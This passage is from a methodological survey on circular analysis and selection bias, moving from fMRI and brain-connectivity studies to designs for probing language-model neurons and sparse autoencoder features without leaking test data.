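Several replies appeared in the same journal issue. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, argued that the studies had drawn their conclusions in a single valid step. In their account, researchers searched the whole brain for voxels whose correlation differed from zero, correcting for the number of voxels, and then reported the correlation only to describe the result. Nichols and Poline (2009), in a *Commentary* on the paper, also thought that Vul and colleagues had overstated their case and had cast doubt on sound methods for testing whether an effect exists. Lazar (2009), in a *Discussion* of the paper, described the problem as one of many selection biases and as neither new nor specific to fMRI.

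Vul and colleagues, in their *Reply to comments* (2009), pointed out that nobody had denied the correlations were inflated. They also accepted that a properly corrected search of the whole brain is a valid way to find correlations that differ from zero. But they rejected the claim that researchers had treated the published correlations as merely descriptive. Eisenberger, Lieberman and Satpute, for example, had used a circular correlation in a 2005 brain-imaging study to argue that brain activity explained nearly five times as much variation in a trait as a questionnaire did.

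The size of the inflation remained uncertain. Of the survey's 78 correlations above 0.74, 66 came from circular analyses, well above the share of papers that used the method. This suggests inflation but doesn't give the true correlations. Vul and colleagues knew of only one reanalysis, by Poldrack and Mumford, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56 after cross-validation, reducing the share of variance explained from 66% to 31%.

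Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but attributed most of the inflation to small samples. With 20 subjects and a threshold of p < 0.001, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant. A true correlation of 0.3 can pass only when noise raises it far above its true value, and in Yarkoni's simulations the significant results averaged 0.73. Choosing the region in advance by anatomy does not prevent this inflation if researchers report only the regions that reach significance. In Yarkoni's example of ten such regions with a true correlation of 0.4, the significant ones averaged 0.69.

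The two explanations are compatible. A small sample makes the errors large, and a threshold applied to the same data then keeps the results with the most favorable errors. Vul and colleagues make a similar point in their reply, comparing circular analysis to the file-drawer problem, in which failed studies go unpublished, except that here the analysis itself discards thousands of voxels. Yarkoni's argument also implies that, if researchers publish only significant probe scores, the average published score will be inflated even for probes whose neurons and layer were fixed in advance.

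### Fatal and benign cases

In Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues' *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (2010), five researchers from different sides of this debate answered the same questions. They agreed that slight distortions were common and severe errors less common, that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size, and that it is never acceptable to base an inference on a circular analysis.

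They disagreed about how much harm the milder practices do. Lindquist said that training and testing a classifier on the same data would disqualify every later result, but he was less worried about a paper that finds a region by a properly corrected search and then reports the size of the effect there. Nichols thought circularity had caused very few false positives but many exaggerated effects, and noted that the exaggeration shrinks to zero as the true effect grows. Poldrack expected serious errors mainly where researchers combined circular analysis with an uncorrected search. Kriegeskorte and Vul would not print circular estimates, whereas the other three would allow them if they were clearly labeled.

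Circular analysis is less serious when a separate, valid test has shown that the effect exists. In the personality studies, the corrected search had already established that some correlation existed, and the circular figure exaggerated its size. A paper that ranks neurons on all its prompts and then reports a probe's accuracy often has no such test. The accuracy is then its only evidence that the concept can be decoded at all, so the circular selection is closer to the decoding example of Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues than to the practices that Lindquist and Nichols were willing to tolerate.

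### The dead salmon

A famous demonstration concerns a different error, testing many voxels without correcting for their number. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. At an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.001, 16 of 8,064 voxels showed a significant response. With either of two standard corrections, none did, even at much looser thresholds.

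About 8 of 8,064 independent tests would pass p < 0.001 by chance. Finding 16 is not surprising, because smoothing makes neighbouring voxels alike, so false positives come in clumps. The researchers' error was that they did not correct for multiple comparisons when testing whether any voxel responded. They did not go on to measure how strongly the voxels they found responded.

In the journal version of the salmon paper, Bennett and colleagues distinguish the failure to correct for multiple comparisons from the circular analyses that Vul and Kriegeskorte had criticised. Correcting for multiple comparisons does not prevent circularity, since the simulation described above produced a false A − B difference even though its search was fully corrected. A researcher can safely choose voxels with a loose, uncorrected threshold if they will be tested on separate data. In a model with 131,072 neurons,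 reporting all the neurons that respond to a concept at p < 0.001 would repeat the salmon error, since about 131 would pass by chance. Building a probe from those neurons and scoring it on the same prompts would be circular.

### Leakage in predictions from brain connectivity

More recently, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2024) measured the inflation directly in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, by running the same prediction with and without the error. They predicted three traits of children and young people from the strength of the connections between 268 brain regions. Each person had nearly 36,000 connections, of which the model used 5%. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual values in one dataset of about 400 to 600 people, depending on the trait.

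| Trait | Connections chosen on training data only | Connections chosen on all data | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Matrix reasoning (a test of abstract reasoning) | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Attention problems | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The weakest effect gained the most, and the pattern held across the study's four datasets. Under the circular analysis, a moderately predictable trait and one that isn't predictable at all both came out at just under 0.5, so the results no longer distinguished them. Rosenblatt and colleagues caution that three traits cannot represent every strength of effect, but their result fits the arithmetic and the gene-expression data in the previous section.

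Inflation also varied with sample size and was smallest in the largest dataset, which had nearly 8,000 children. When the researchers drew samples of 400 from it, the inflation for matrix reasoning ranged from 0.10 to 0.71 across single runs of cross-validation, so no standard correction could have recovered the true figure. The weights of the model built on the selected connections correlated with those of the clean model at only 0.39 to 0.72, which undermines any conclusion about which connections matter.

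Other leaks between the training and test data did far less harm. Using all the data to adjust for differences between scanners, a step that does not involve the trait being predicted, changed the correlations by at most 0.01. Using all the data to remove the influence of variables such as age slightly lowered them. The harm came mainly from choosing features with the test labels and from including the same people in both the training and test sets. Rosenblatt and colleagues mention a widely cited 2017 article on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people. When researchers later reanalysed it without the leak in feature selection, the model had no predictive power, and the article has since been retracted.

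However, a large drop after an audit does not always come from selection. In *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026) audited a system that appeared to detect autism with a balanced accuracy of 0.999. They found five leaks, including the use of the test site to choose which saved version of the network to use. With all five closed, the network's AUROC on brain scans was 0.648. But most of the original score had come from two questionnaire datasets in which adding up the answers gives the label. Removing those datasets lowered balanced accuracy by 0.362. Choosing the network without the test site and replacing some outputs that had been generated from the labels together lowered it by a further 0.080.

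### From voxels to neurons

Choosing neurons raises much the same statistical problem as choosing voxels, because language models and brain scans both offer roughly 100,000 candidates, while there may be only hundreds of labelled examples. A brain region is usually a connected block of voxels, which limits how closely a selection can follow the noise. Neurons lack this safeguard because they have no meaningful neighbours within a layer, so a ranking picks them from anywhere, as the p < 0.001 rule did with voxels in the decoding example.

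With language models, though, the noise comes from which prompts the researcher happened to collect. Two scans of a volunteer seeing the same picture differ, whereas a model that processes the same prompt twice produces the same activations apart from tiny rounding differences. Measurement noise therefore doesn't put a ceiling on a probe's score like the one Vul and colleagues calculated for fMRI.

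An fMRI researcher studying one person's brain can choose voxels on odd runs and test them on even runs, even if the pictures are the same, because each run has its own measurement noise. Running the same prompts through a language model again only reproduces the training data, so the test needs different prompts, and they should not be near-copies either. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues warn against splitting alternate images from one run between the selection and test sets, because noise in one image carries over to the next. Similarly, prompts written from a single template can share accidents of wording.

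In other respects, researchers who study language models have an easier task. Yarkoni calculated that an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 at p < 0.001 requires 60 subjects. Scanning that many people is slow and expensive, whereas running a few thousand new prompts may take minutes. Language model results can also be replicated more exactly. Vul and colleagues note in their reply that it is hard to say when two studies have found the same location in different brains. A neuron in a published model is the same in every copy, so anyone can test a paper's list of neurons on fresh prompts.

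Labels are often harder to get than prompts, because someone may have to judge each example or the behavior may be rare. On a test set like Jalal-Kamali's 100 prompts, the AUROC of a direction with no predictive value has a standard deviation of about 0.06, and rerunning the same prompts does not reduce it.

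## Designs that keep selection away from the test data

Kriegeskorte and colleagues closed their 2009 paper with a policy for avoiding circular analysis that applies almost unchanged to probing. Researchers should first ask whether they need to select anything. If they do, they should try to show that the selection criterion is statistically independent of the result when there is no real effect. If they can show this, they can use all the data for both selection and measurement. Otherwise, they should select on one part of the data and measure the result on another.

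### Fixing the layer without the test labels

In brain imaging, a researcher can avoid selection by testing every voxel and correcting for the number of tests. Similarly, a probing study can report the score at every layer. This is practical for 32 layers but not for 131,072 neurons, and it no longer prevents selection if the abstract then quotes the highest score.

Alternatively, the researcher can fix the layer before computing any scores. Kriegeskorte and colleagues give the example of a brain region defined purely by anatomy, such as the amygdala. A probing study might similarly use the layer halfway through the model or one that worked well on another dataset. Taking the layer from an earlier paper is safe only if it wasn't chosen using the same test set, and this overlap can easily happen with public benchmarks.

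Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection*, chose layers using datasets other than the one being tested. They wanted to detect a model's false answers from its activations in a new domain, with labels for as few as 25 questions. They had six question-answering datasets and treated each in turn as the new domain. They split each of the other five into 70% for fitting and 30% for validation. At every candidate layer, they computed the difference between the average activations for true and false answers in the fitting part, then measured the AUROC of that direction on the validation part. They kept the layer with the highest average AUROC across the five datasets, so no label from the new domain influenced the choice. That layer may be a poor choice for the new domain, but a poor choice lowers the reported score instead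 of inflating it.

Some selection criteria bias the result even though they look independent of it. Suppose a researcher keeps the neurons that differ most among several categories of prompt, regardless of which category is highest, and then tests the difference between two of those categories on the same prompts. Even in pure noise, the chosen neurons tend to show a large difference one way or the other, so the test gives too many false positives in both directions. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn against this kind of selection and put the burden on the researcher to show that a criterion can't bias the result.

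### A three-way split

With enough labelled prompts, the simplest clean design is the split into training, validation and test data.

1. Set aside the test prompts before using any labels.
2. Divide the remaining prompts into training and validation data.
3. For each candidate probe (a combination of layer, number of neurons and penalty), rank the neurons, compute the scaling of the activations and fit the weights on the training prompts.
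4. Compare the candidates on the validation prompts and pick one.
5. Score it once on the test prompts and report that score, whatever it is.

Researchers can explore the training and validation data freely and fit models of any complexity, as long as they do not use the test data to guide further exploration. The winning candidate's validation score is subject to the winner's curse, so it should not be the main reported result.

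Cross-validation inside the training data can replace the separate validation set. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used this design to probe Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each behavior, they ran five-fold cross-validation on the training data at all 32 layers and chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. This gave layer 12 for deception, layer 20 for high-stakes situations and layer 19 for sycophancy. They then scored the probes on datasets they had not used to choose the layers.

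For deception, every layer from 11 to 20 had a cross-validated AUROC of at least 0.996, so the choice among them was close to arbitrary. A tie-breaking rule is useful in such cases because without one a researcher could choose a layer using the test scores.

Bajwa and Poesio compared five kinds of probe but chose the layer using only one of them, a difference between class averages. They acknowledge that this slightly favors that method. Because they chose the layer on training data, the choice doesn't bias their evidence of decodability, but the comparison between methods would be fairer if each method had its own layer, chosen on the same data.

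### Nested cross-validation

A three-way split leaves little test data when labels are scarce. If a researcher divides 400 prompts 60/20/20, only 80 are left for testing, and an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about five points. Nested cross-validation uses every prompt as test data once, with a probe that was selected and trained without that prompt.

1. Divide the prompts into five outer parts and set one aside as test data.
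2. Run an ordinary cross-validation within the other four parts. For every combination of layer, number of neurons and penalty, and in every inner fold, rank the neurons, compute the scaling and fit the weights on the inner training prompts. Then score the probe on the inner validation prompts.
3. Take the combination with the best average inner score. Rank the neurons, compute the scaling and fit the weights again, now using all four parts.
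4. Score this probe once on the part set aside, and record the layer and neurons it uses.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with each of the other outer parts as test data, and average the five scores.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues concede that repeating the selection in every fold is cumbersome, but their decoding example shows why it is necessary. The computation is usually manageable for a language model because the activations need to be computed only once. A search over 32 layers and ten penalties, with five outer and five inner folds, requires 8,000 small probe fits. Jalal-Kamali's study of clarifying questions already had an inner loop for choosing the penalty, and choosing the layer in the same loop would have kept selection on the test data from biasing the headline figure.

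As in the gene-expression studies, the average score describes the whole procedure, because the five outer probes may use different layers and neurons. If the average is 78%, someone who applies the procedure to about 320 similar prompts can expect a probe that is right about 78% of the time. To name a particular neuron or layer, the researcher can run the selection once on all the data, but then needs new prompts to measure how well that choice performs.

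### Keeping related prompts together

In all these designs, paraphrases of the same text, both members of a contrast pair, and prompts from a shared template have to stay together on one side of each split. In nested cross-validation, this applies to the inner folds as well as the outer ones.

Which examples to keep together depends on the data. Li and colleagues used three wordings of each question and five responses to each wording, and kept all 15 responses together. Bajwa and Poesio kept contrast pairs together in their cross-validation. In their deception data, both members of a pair contain the same fact verbatim and differ only in whether the instructions describe the assistant as honest or deceptive.

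In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) trained probes to tell Python functions with security flaws from their repaired versions. Code from the same project often shares names, style and whole passages, so Wiryadi kept each software project entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. The same rule applied to the cross-validation folds used to choose the layer, the penalty and the method for combining tokens. Across five models, the selected configurations averaged an AUROC of 0.84 in cross-validation and 0.81 on 152 functions from other projects. Selection would produce a small drop like this, but with 152 functions it could also be chance.

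When in doubt, splitting by the larger group is safer. If a study claims that a probe detects false statements in general, splitting by template is a better test of that claim than splitting by statement, because a user's statements won't follow the study's templates.

Grouping also affects how precisely a test set measures accuracy. Suppose a test set has 1,500 responses, 15 for each of 100 questions, and the probe's errors on responses to the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the measured accuracy is then 1 + 14 × 0.5 = 8 times as large as for independent responses, so the 1,500 responses give about as much information as 190 independent ones. A confidence interval that treated all 1,500 as independent would be nearly three times too narrow.

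### The noise probe, built both ways

The table shows the average accuracy that each design would give for the earlier example of a probe built from pure noise, with 131,072 neurons and 400 prompts.

| How the researcher ranks the neurons | Reported accuracy, 20 neurons | Reported accuracy, 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| On all 400 prompts, then trains on 200 and tests on 200 | 82% | 96% |
| On all 400 prompts, then runs five-fold cross-validation | About 82% | About 96% |
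| On the 200 training prompts, then tests on the other 200 | 50% | 50% |
| Again inside every training part of a cross-validation | 50% | 50% |

The five-fold cross-validation in the second row gives no protection because it starts only after the neurons have been selected. In the third row, the probe still reaches an accuracy of about 90% on its training prompts with 20 neurons and over 99% with 100. The selection fits noise as much as before, but this overfitting now shows up in the test results.

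### A permutation null with selection inside

A score of 60% on a small test set might be signal or luck. According to Kriegeskorte and colleagues, a significance test has to determine how often a result at least this strong would occur if the data were only noise and the researcher had searched them in the same way. A permutation test estimates this by simulation.

1. Run the whole procedure on the real labels and record the score.
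2. Shuffle the labels and run the whole procedure again, including the ranking of neurons, the choice of layer and the tuning.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, say 999.
4. Count the shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one, add one, and divide by 1,000. This is the p-value.

A common mistake is to choose the neurons with the real labels and shuffle the labels only afterwards. In the noise example with 20 neurons, the shuffled scores would then centre on 50% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The circular score of 82% would be nine standard deviations higher, so it would appear significant. If the researcher ranks the neurons again after every shuffle, the shuffled runs also score about 82%, which shows that the real result is no better than chance would produce.

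A correct permutation test can therefore expose a circular procedure, but it can't correct the inflated accuracy. If the real labels had given 92% and the shuffled ones 82%, the researcher would have good evidence of some signal but still wouldn't know how accurate the probe is on new prompts. To measure that, the researcher has to choose the features without using the test data. The permutation test also can't show where the signal comes from, since a probe on a network with random weights might do just as well.

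The same method works for studies that report every layer. In each shuffled run, the researcher records the highest score across all layers, then counts a layer as significant only if its real score exceeds 95% of those maxima. Neighbouring layers also have similar scores in the shuffled runs, so the threshold already reflects the effective number of choices, and the researcher doesn't need to estimate it.

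Shuffling the labels has to keep the groups intact. With contrast pairs, the researcher should randomly decide whether to swap the labels within each pair. If all prompts from a template share a label, the researcher should shuffle the labels among templates. Shuffling labels among individual prompts would break up the groups and usually make chance results look less variable than they are.

Combining 999 shuffles with the nested search described earlier would take about eight million fits. A probe based on the difference between class averages takes less computation because it needs no iterative fitting, and Bajwa and Poesio used it to choose layers for that reason.

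Kriegeskorte and colleagues also recommend running the complete analysis on random numbers, as they did in their brain-scan work. They caution that passing this check does not prove an analysis sound. For example, near-duplicate prompts on both sides of a split would inflate a score on real activations, but the check would not reveal this because random activations contain no duplicates.

### When there are too few labels to split

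In 2009, Kriegeskorte and colleagues also suggested measuring the effect of selection and correcting for it, but knew of nobody in their field who had done so. Statisticians have since developed several methods that might help when a researcher can't set aside a separate test set.

One method, conditional inference, calculates a confidence interval for the top-scoring option's true accuracy, given that it scored highest. Suppose the best of 32 layers scores 77.0% and the runner-up 76.8%. If the best layer had scored below 76.8%, the paper would have reported the runner-up instead. The reported layer's score therefore had to be above 76.8%, whatever its true accuracy, and a score barely above that threshold is weak evidence that the true accuracy is high. An interval that accounts for this can extend far below 77.0%. The standard version, the polyhedral method, gives very wide and sometimes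 infinite intervals when the top scores are close, as those of neighbouring layers usually are.

Bakshi and colleagues get shorter intervals by adding some randomness to the choice. The researcher picks an option with a probability that rises steeply with its score, so the choice is usually the best one. The researcher sets the amount of randomness by deciding beforehand how much quality to give up on average. Because the probability of each choice is known, the method can correct exactly for the selection if the scores are normally distributed. In a simulated example, polyhedral intervals were about six times as long as theirs. Splitting the data gave intervals closer in length to theirs, but led to noticeably worse choices because only half the data was used for selection.

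The method assumes that the scores are approximately normal and that the researcher can estimate how their errors correlate. These assumptions are reasonable for 32 layers and a few hundred prompts, but not for 131,072 neurons. The method gives a separate interval for each selected option, not one for a probe that combines 100 of them. The randomness has to be part of the original choice, so a researcher who has already picked the top layer without it can't apply the method afterwards.

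Data thinning splits each observation in two, instead of dividing the observations into two sets. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this for several families of distributions. For a normal observation x with variance σ², the researcher draws x₁ from a normal distribution with mean x/2 and variance σ²/4, and sets x₂ = x − x₁. The two parts are independent, and each has half the original mean and variance. The researcher could then choose neurons using the x₁ values and test them using the x₂ values, so every prompt would contribute to both steps.

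The parts are independent only if the researcher knows σ². If the true variance is twice the assumed one, the two parts have a correlation of one third, and some of the circularity returns. Probing data also fit the method badly. Neufeld and colleagues note that it can't split yes-or-no variables, which rules out the labels. Activations might work if they are normally distributed within each class, but thinning a layer of 4,096 neurons together requires knowing about 8.4 million variances and covariances.

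Even if these conditions held, thinning would gain little over ordinary splitting. Neufeld and colleagues prove that, for independent observations from the same distribution, both methods divide the information between the two parts in the same way. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) shows that thinning and splitting are special cases of one principle. Thinning is more useful when splitting doesn't work, as in checking a clustering, where the researcher needs a cluster for every observation.

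The reusable holdout addresses a different shortage, that of fresh test sets. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes that researchers consult the test set, which it calls the holdout, only through a program. The researcher submits a probe, and the program compares its accuracy on the training and holdout data. If the two are close, the program returns the training accuracy, so the researcher learns only that the probe has not overfitted. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout accuracy with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, the program stops answering.

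They demonstrated the problem with a practice that could pass for careful replication. They generated 10,000 noise variables for 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. The simulated analyst kept only variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded a modest threshold in each. The analyst then took the 500 with the strongest training correlations and combined them using their training signs. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the holdout data, although its true accuracy was 50%. A researcher makes the same mistake by keeping only the neurons that "replicate" on the test prompts and then scoring a probe on those prompts. In the same experiment, the program prevented the classifier from overfitting to the holdout data.

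The mathematical guarantee requires many independent examples from a single distribution. With the smallest possible budget, the bound in the paper's theorem is about 5.5 million holdout examples for answering 100 questions to within five points with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues say the settings behind the proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used looser ones. The number of overfitted probes that the program can catch grows at most with the square of the holdout's size, a limit that *The Generic Holdout* (2018) cites as a reason for proposing a different mechanism. The reusable holdout therefore suits a large shared benchmark better than a study with 400 prompts.

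For most probing studies with few labels, nested cross-validation is the better choice, since it needs no assumption about how the activations are distributed.

### What clean designs cost

Kriegeskorte and colleagues describe data used for selection as "used up". In return, the researcher gets a specific hypothesis, such as that these 20 neurons separate true statements from false ones, which generally takes less data to test than a vague one. If the best valid analysis can't detect an effect, they recommend collecting more data or accepting that there is no evidence for it. For exploratory work, they prefer a valid test with a looser threshold, such as p < 0.1 or 0.2, over a circular one, because the researcher knows the valid test's error rate.

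Selecting on less data also makes the choices less stable. Researchers often check stability by counting how many cross-validation folds choose the same neurons, but this can overstate stability. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their prompts, so even noise neurons will often reappear. A better check is to run the selection separately on two halves of the data with no prompts in common. In the noise example, two lists of 20 neurons chosen this way would almost never overlap.

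A test set also becomes less reliable with reuse. Each time a researcher sees a test score and changes the probe in response, a little information about the test labels enters the next version. Suppose a group tries one new probe a week for a year and reports the best score. If the probes all have a true accuracy of 70% and independent errors, the best score on 200 prompts will be about 7 points too high, even if the group keeps training and test data separate every week. A group that combines many small improvements, each chosen for its test score, can inflate the score even more, as happened with the classifier built from 500 noise variables. The same bias can arise across a whole field when everyone uses one benchmark. The most dependable remedy is to write new test prompts and hold them back until the probe is final.

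### A checklist for reading a probing paper

Kriegeskorte and colleagues advise readers not to accept a result until they are sure that circular analysis can't have produced it. For a probing paper, these checks cover most of the ground:

- List the choices behind the headline score, including the layer, token position, neurons or features, sign, penalty and type of probe. For each one, find out which data the researchers used to make it.
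- Look for the order of events. "We trained on 80% and tested on 20%" is not enough if the researchers ranked the neurons before the split.
- See whether the headline is the highest point of a curve or table of test scores. If it is, note the number of options and the size of the test set.
- Check that paraphrases, contrast pairs and prompts from one template stay on the same side of every split, and judge the size of the test set by the number of groups.
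- If there is a permutation test, check that the researchers repeated the selection after each shuffle.
- Compare the claim with what the score measures. A nested cross-validation score supports a procedure, and a claim about one named neuron or layer needs its own test on new prompts.
- Find out how often the researchers, or others before them, had already used the test set.
- If the paper doesn't say how the researchers made a choice, treat that choice as possibly circular.

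## Neurons and sparse autoencoder features picked for a concept

Researchers who look for a concept in individual neurons usually rank the neurons in a layer by how closely their activations follow the labels, keep the top k, and score a probe that uses only those. This is the same procedure as choosing voxels and then decoding from them, and it is circular if the ranking uses any test labels. Several well-known neuron studies avoid this mistake in their main results. It is harder to show that the concept is located in the particular neurons ranked highest.

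### How researchers rank neurons

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) compares three ways to rank neurons. In the most common one, the researcher trains a linear probe on all the neurons and ranks them by the absolute size of their probe weights. If two neurons carry the same signal, the probe may split the weight between them or put it all on one, depending on the regularization penalty, so a useful neuron can rank low.

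The Gaussian probe assumes that the activations in each class follow a multivariate normal distribution. A researcher can get the distribution for a subset of neurons by deleting the other neurons' entries from the mean and covariance matrix, without retraining the probe. This makes it practical to search step by step, starting with the best single neuron and repeatedly adding the neuron that improves classification most.

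The third method needs no probe. For each label z, the researcher computes q(z), the average activation vector of the examples with that label. Neuron j then gets the score

rⱼ = Σ |qⱼ(z) − qⱼ(z′)|, summed over pairs of labels z and z′.

With two labels, this is simply the absolute difference between the class means.

To evaluate a ranking, the researcher trains a new probe on the top k neurons, scores it on test data and repeats this for different values of k. A ranking by probe weights normally comes from the training data, because the researcher fits the probe on it. But a researcher can easily compute class means on the whole dataset by mistake, because the calculation doesn't require a split.

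### Two early studies and their splits

*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) ranked neurons by probe weights in four models, including BERT, a widely used early language model. Joining the activations from all of BERT's layers gave 9,984 neurons per word. The probes predicted four kinds of linguistic label, from parts of speech to CCG supertags, which describe a word's grammatical role in detail using 1,272 labels.

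They fitted the probes on training sentences and reported accuracy on a blind test set. To find the smallest sufficient set, they added neurons in ranked order, 1% at a time, and retrained the probe until its accuracy was within half a percentage point of that of the probe using every neuron. For parts of speech in BERT, 400 neurons gave 95.9% accuracy, compared with 96.0% for all 9,984.

Durrani and colleagues also had to choose the strength of two penalties and the number of neurons to keep. In describing these searches, they do not say which data they used, but they had a development set and report results on it. Even a search on the test data could hardly have affected the result, because the part-of-speech test set has 1,963 sentences. Assuming 20 words per sentence, an accuracy near 96% has a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so picking the best of 100 independent settings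 would raise it by only about a quarter of a point.

They ran a more revealing check on the ranking by giving the trained probe only the top 20%, a random 20% or the bottom 20% of neurons and setting all the others to zero. The table shows test accuracy for BERT.

| Task | All neurons | Top 20% | Random 20% | Bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 96.0% | 90.2% | 28.5% | 16.9% |
| Semantic tags | 92.1% | 84.3% | 64.3% | 59.0% |
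| Dividing sentences into phrases | 95.0% | 89.0% | 75.8% | 66.8% |
| CCG supertags | 92.2% | 75.1% | 71.1% | 59.1% |

For parts of speech, the ranking clearly separates useful neurons from less useful ones. For supertags, the top fifth of neurons beats a random fifth by only four points, which Durrani and colleagues attribute to information being spread redundantly across the network. The 75.1% is a valid test score, but it gives little evidence of where in BERT the information is.

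In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched for small sets of neurons more systematically. They trained k-sparse probes, which use at most k neurons, for more than 100 concepts in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They probed neurons inside the feed-forward layers instead of the residual stream. The model applies a nonlinear function to each of these neurons separately, which makes a single neuron more likely to have a meaning of its own.

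They first kept the neurons with the largest class-mean differences. For small k, they then used an algorithm that provably finds the best subset of those neurons. For larger k, they fitted a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights and refitted the probe on those, repeating this with ever smaller sets. They scored the final probes on held-out data with F1, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that the probe finds). They don't specify which data they used for the first filter when they introduce it, but that is no reason to assume that it included test examples.

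One choice did depend on held-out scores. To compare models of different sizes, Gurnee and colleagues report the highest held-out F1 over all layers. The smallest model has 6 layers and the largest has 32, so the larger models have more chances to score high by luck.

They also ran a control on the dataset of two-word phrases described below. They multiplied the activations by a random matrix, which gave the same number of candidates with the same information, and searched again for single predictors. The best neurons predicted the phrases better than the best random directions. This advantage can't come from having more chances at a lucky match, because both searches tried equally many candidates.

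Gurnee and colleagues' case studies show how a neuron can pass a held-out test without being specific to the concept. They looked for neurons that respond to 21 two-word phrases, such as "prime factors", but not to either word in other combinations. They found many that separated the phrases from those other combinations almost perfectly. On a much larger body of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One that detected "prime factors" was also active on "International Coven". The test examples could not have revealed this, because they contained the same narrow range of alternatives as the training examples.

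Another neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but fewer than half of its activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly sampled negative examples to affect the score.

### When a poor ranking scores well

Antverg and Belinkov tested whether probe accuracy is a good measure of a neuron ranking. They used a multilingual version of BERT with 768 neurons per layer and studied grammatical attributes such as tense and gender in nine languages. Testing three layers for each language and attribute gave 156 configurations. In each configuration, they combined each of two probes, one linear and one Gaussian, with seven orderings of the neurons: the three rankings, their reverses, and a random order.

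Each probe usually did best with a ranking in its proper order, worse with a random order and worst with the reversed ranking, so the rankings contain real information. Across probes, however, every properly ordered set beat every random set, and every random set beat every reversed one, in only about half of the configurations. In some of the others, once the sets were large enough, the Gaussian probe scored higher with random or even bottom-ranked neurons than the linear probe did with its own top-ranked neurons. In the rest, the linear probe with random or bottom-ranked neurons beat the Gaussian probe with its top-ranked ones.

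Earlier studies had scored each neuron ranking with the same probe that produced it, so a strong probe could make a poor ranking look good. The Gaussian probe had an advantage in some configurations partly because it memorised which words had which labels, as its low selectivity on control tasks showed. It failed in other configurations because few of the informative neurons had normally distributed activations. With small sets of neurons, the linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian probe's ranking than with its own.

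They then tested which neurons the model uses. To change an attribute of a word, such as its tense, they shifted the word's top k neurons towards their average activations for words with a different value, such as past instead of present. They took larger steps for higher-ranked neurons. They counted an edit as successful if the model's output kept the same dictionary word but changed the attribute, such as "made" instead of "makes". They computed the averages on training data, chose the step size on development data and made the edits on test data, so this evidence isn't circular.

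The Gaussian ranking was best for prediction with few neurons but usually worst for changing the output. For number (singular or plural) in Spanish at layer 12, shifting 80 neurons from the class-mean ranking changed the output as intended for 40% of words. The probe-weight ranking reached 23% with 150 neurons, and the Gaussian ranking reached 16% with 140. In a second multilingual model, the class-mean and probe-weight rankings did about equally well, and the Gaussian ranking again did worst.

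However, the test partly favors the class-mean ranking by design. The edit moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its class means, and this ranking puts the neurons with the largest differences first, so it produces the largest edits for a given number of neurons. The Gaussian ranking's weak performance compared with the probe-weight ranking is better evidence that predictive neurons can differ from the neurons the model uses.

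The effect of changing the selected neurons also depends on the type of intervention. When Antverg and Belinkov shifted the top 50 neurons for Spanish gender at layer 2, the output changed for 49% of words, and for 37% of words it changed as intended. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero changed only 1% of outputs, none of them as intended. In most configurations, setting about 400 of the 768 neurons at layer 2 to zero had no effect on the output.

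### Thousands of candidates in a single layer

Sparse autoencoders were meant to solve the problem of neurons that respond to many unrelated things, but they also greatly increase the number of candidates to search. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied a single layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B using autoencoders with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million features. The residual stream at that layer has only 3,584 neurons. The 131,000-feature autoencoder alone has as many candidates as all 32 layers of neurons in the earlier noise example.

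In that example, with 100 prompts per class, the best noise neuron reached an AUROC of about 0.69. A million candidates would raise this only to about 0.70. But most autoencoder features are inactive on most inputs, so judging a feature by the few inputs that activate it can mislead researchers. If a feature unrelated to the concept is active on 5 of the 200 prompts, the chance that all five are positive examples is about 3%. About 300 of 10,000 such features would therefore look perfectly specific to the concept. Their AUROC would be only 0.525, because they are inactive on 95 of the 100 positive prompts. This makes AUROC a safer criterion here than the share of a feature's activations that match the concept.

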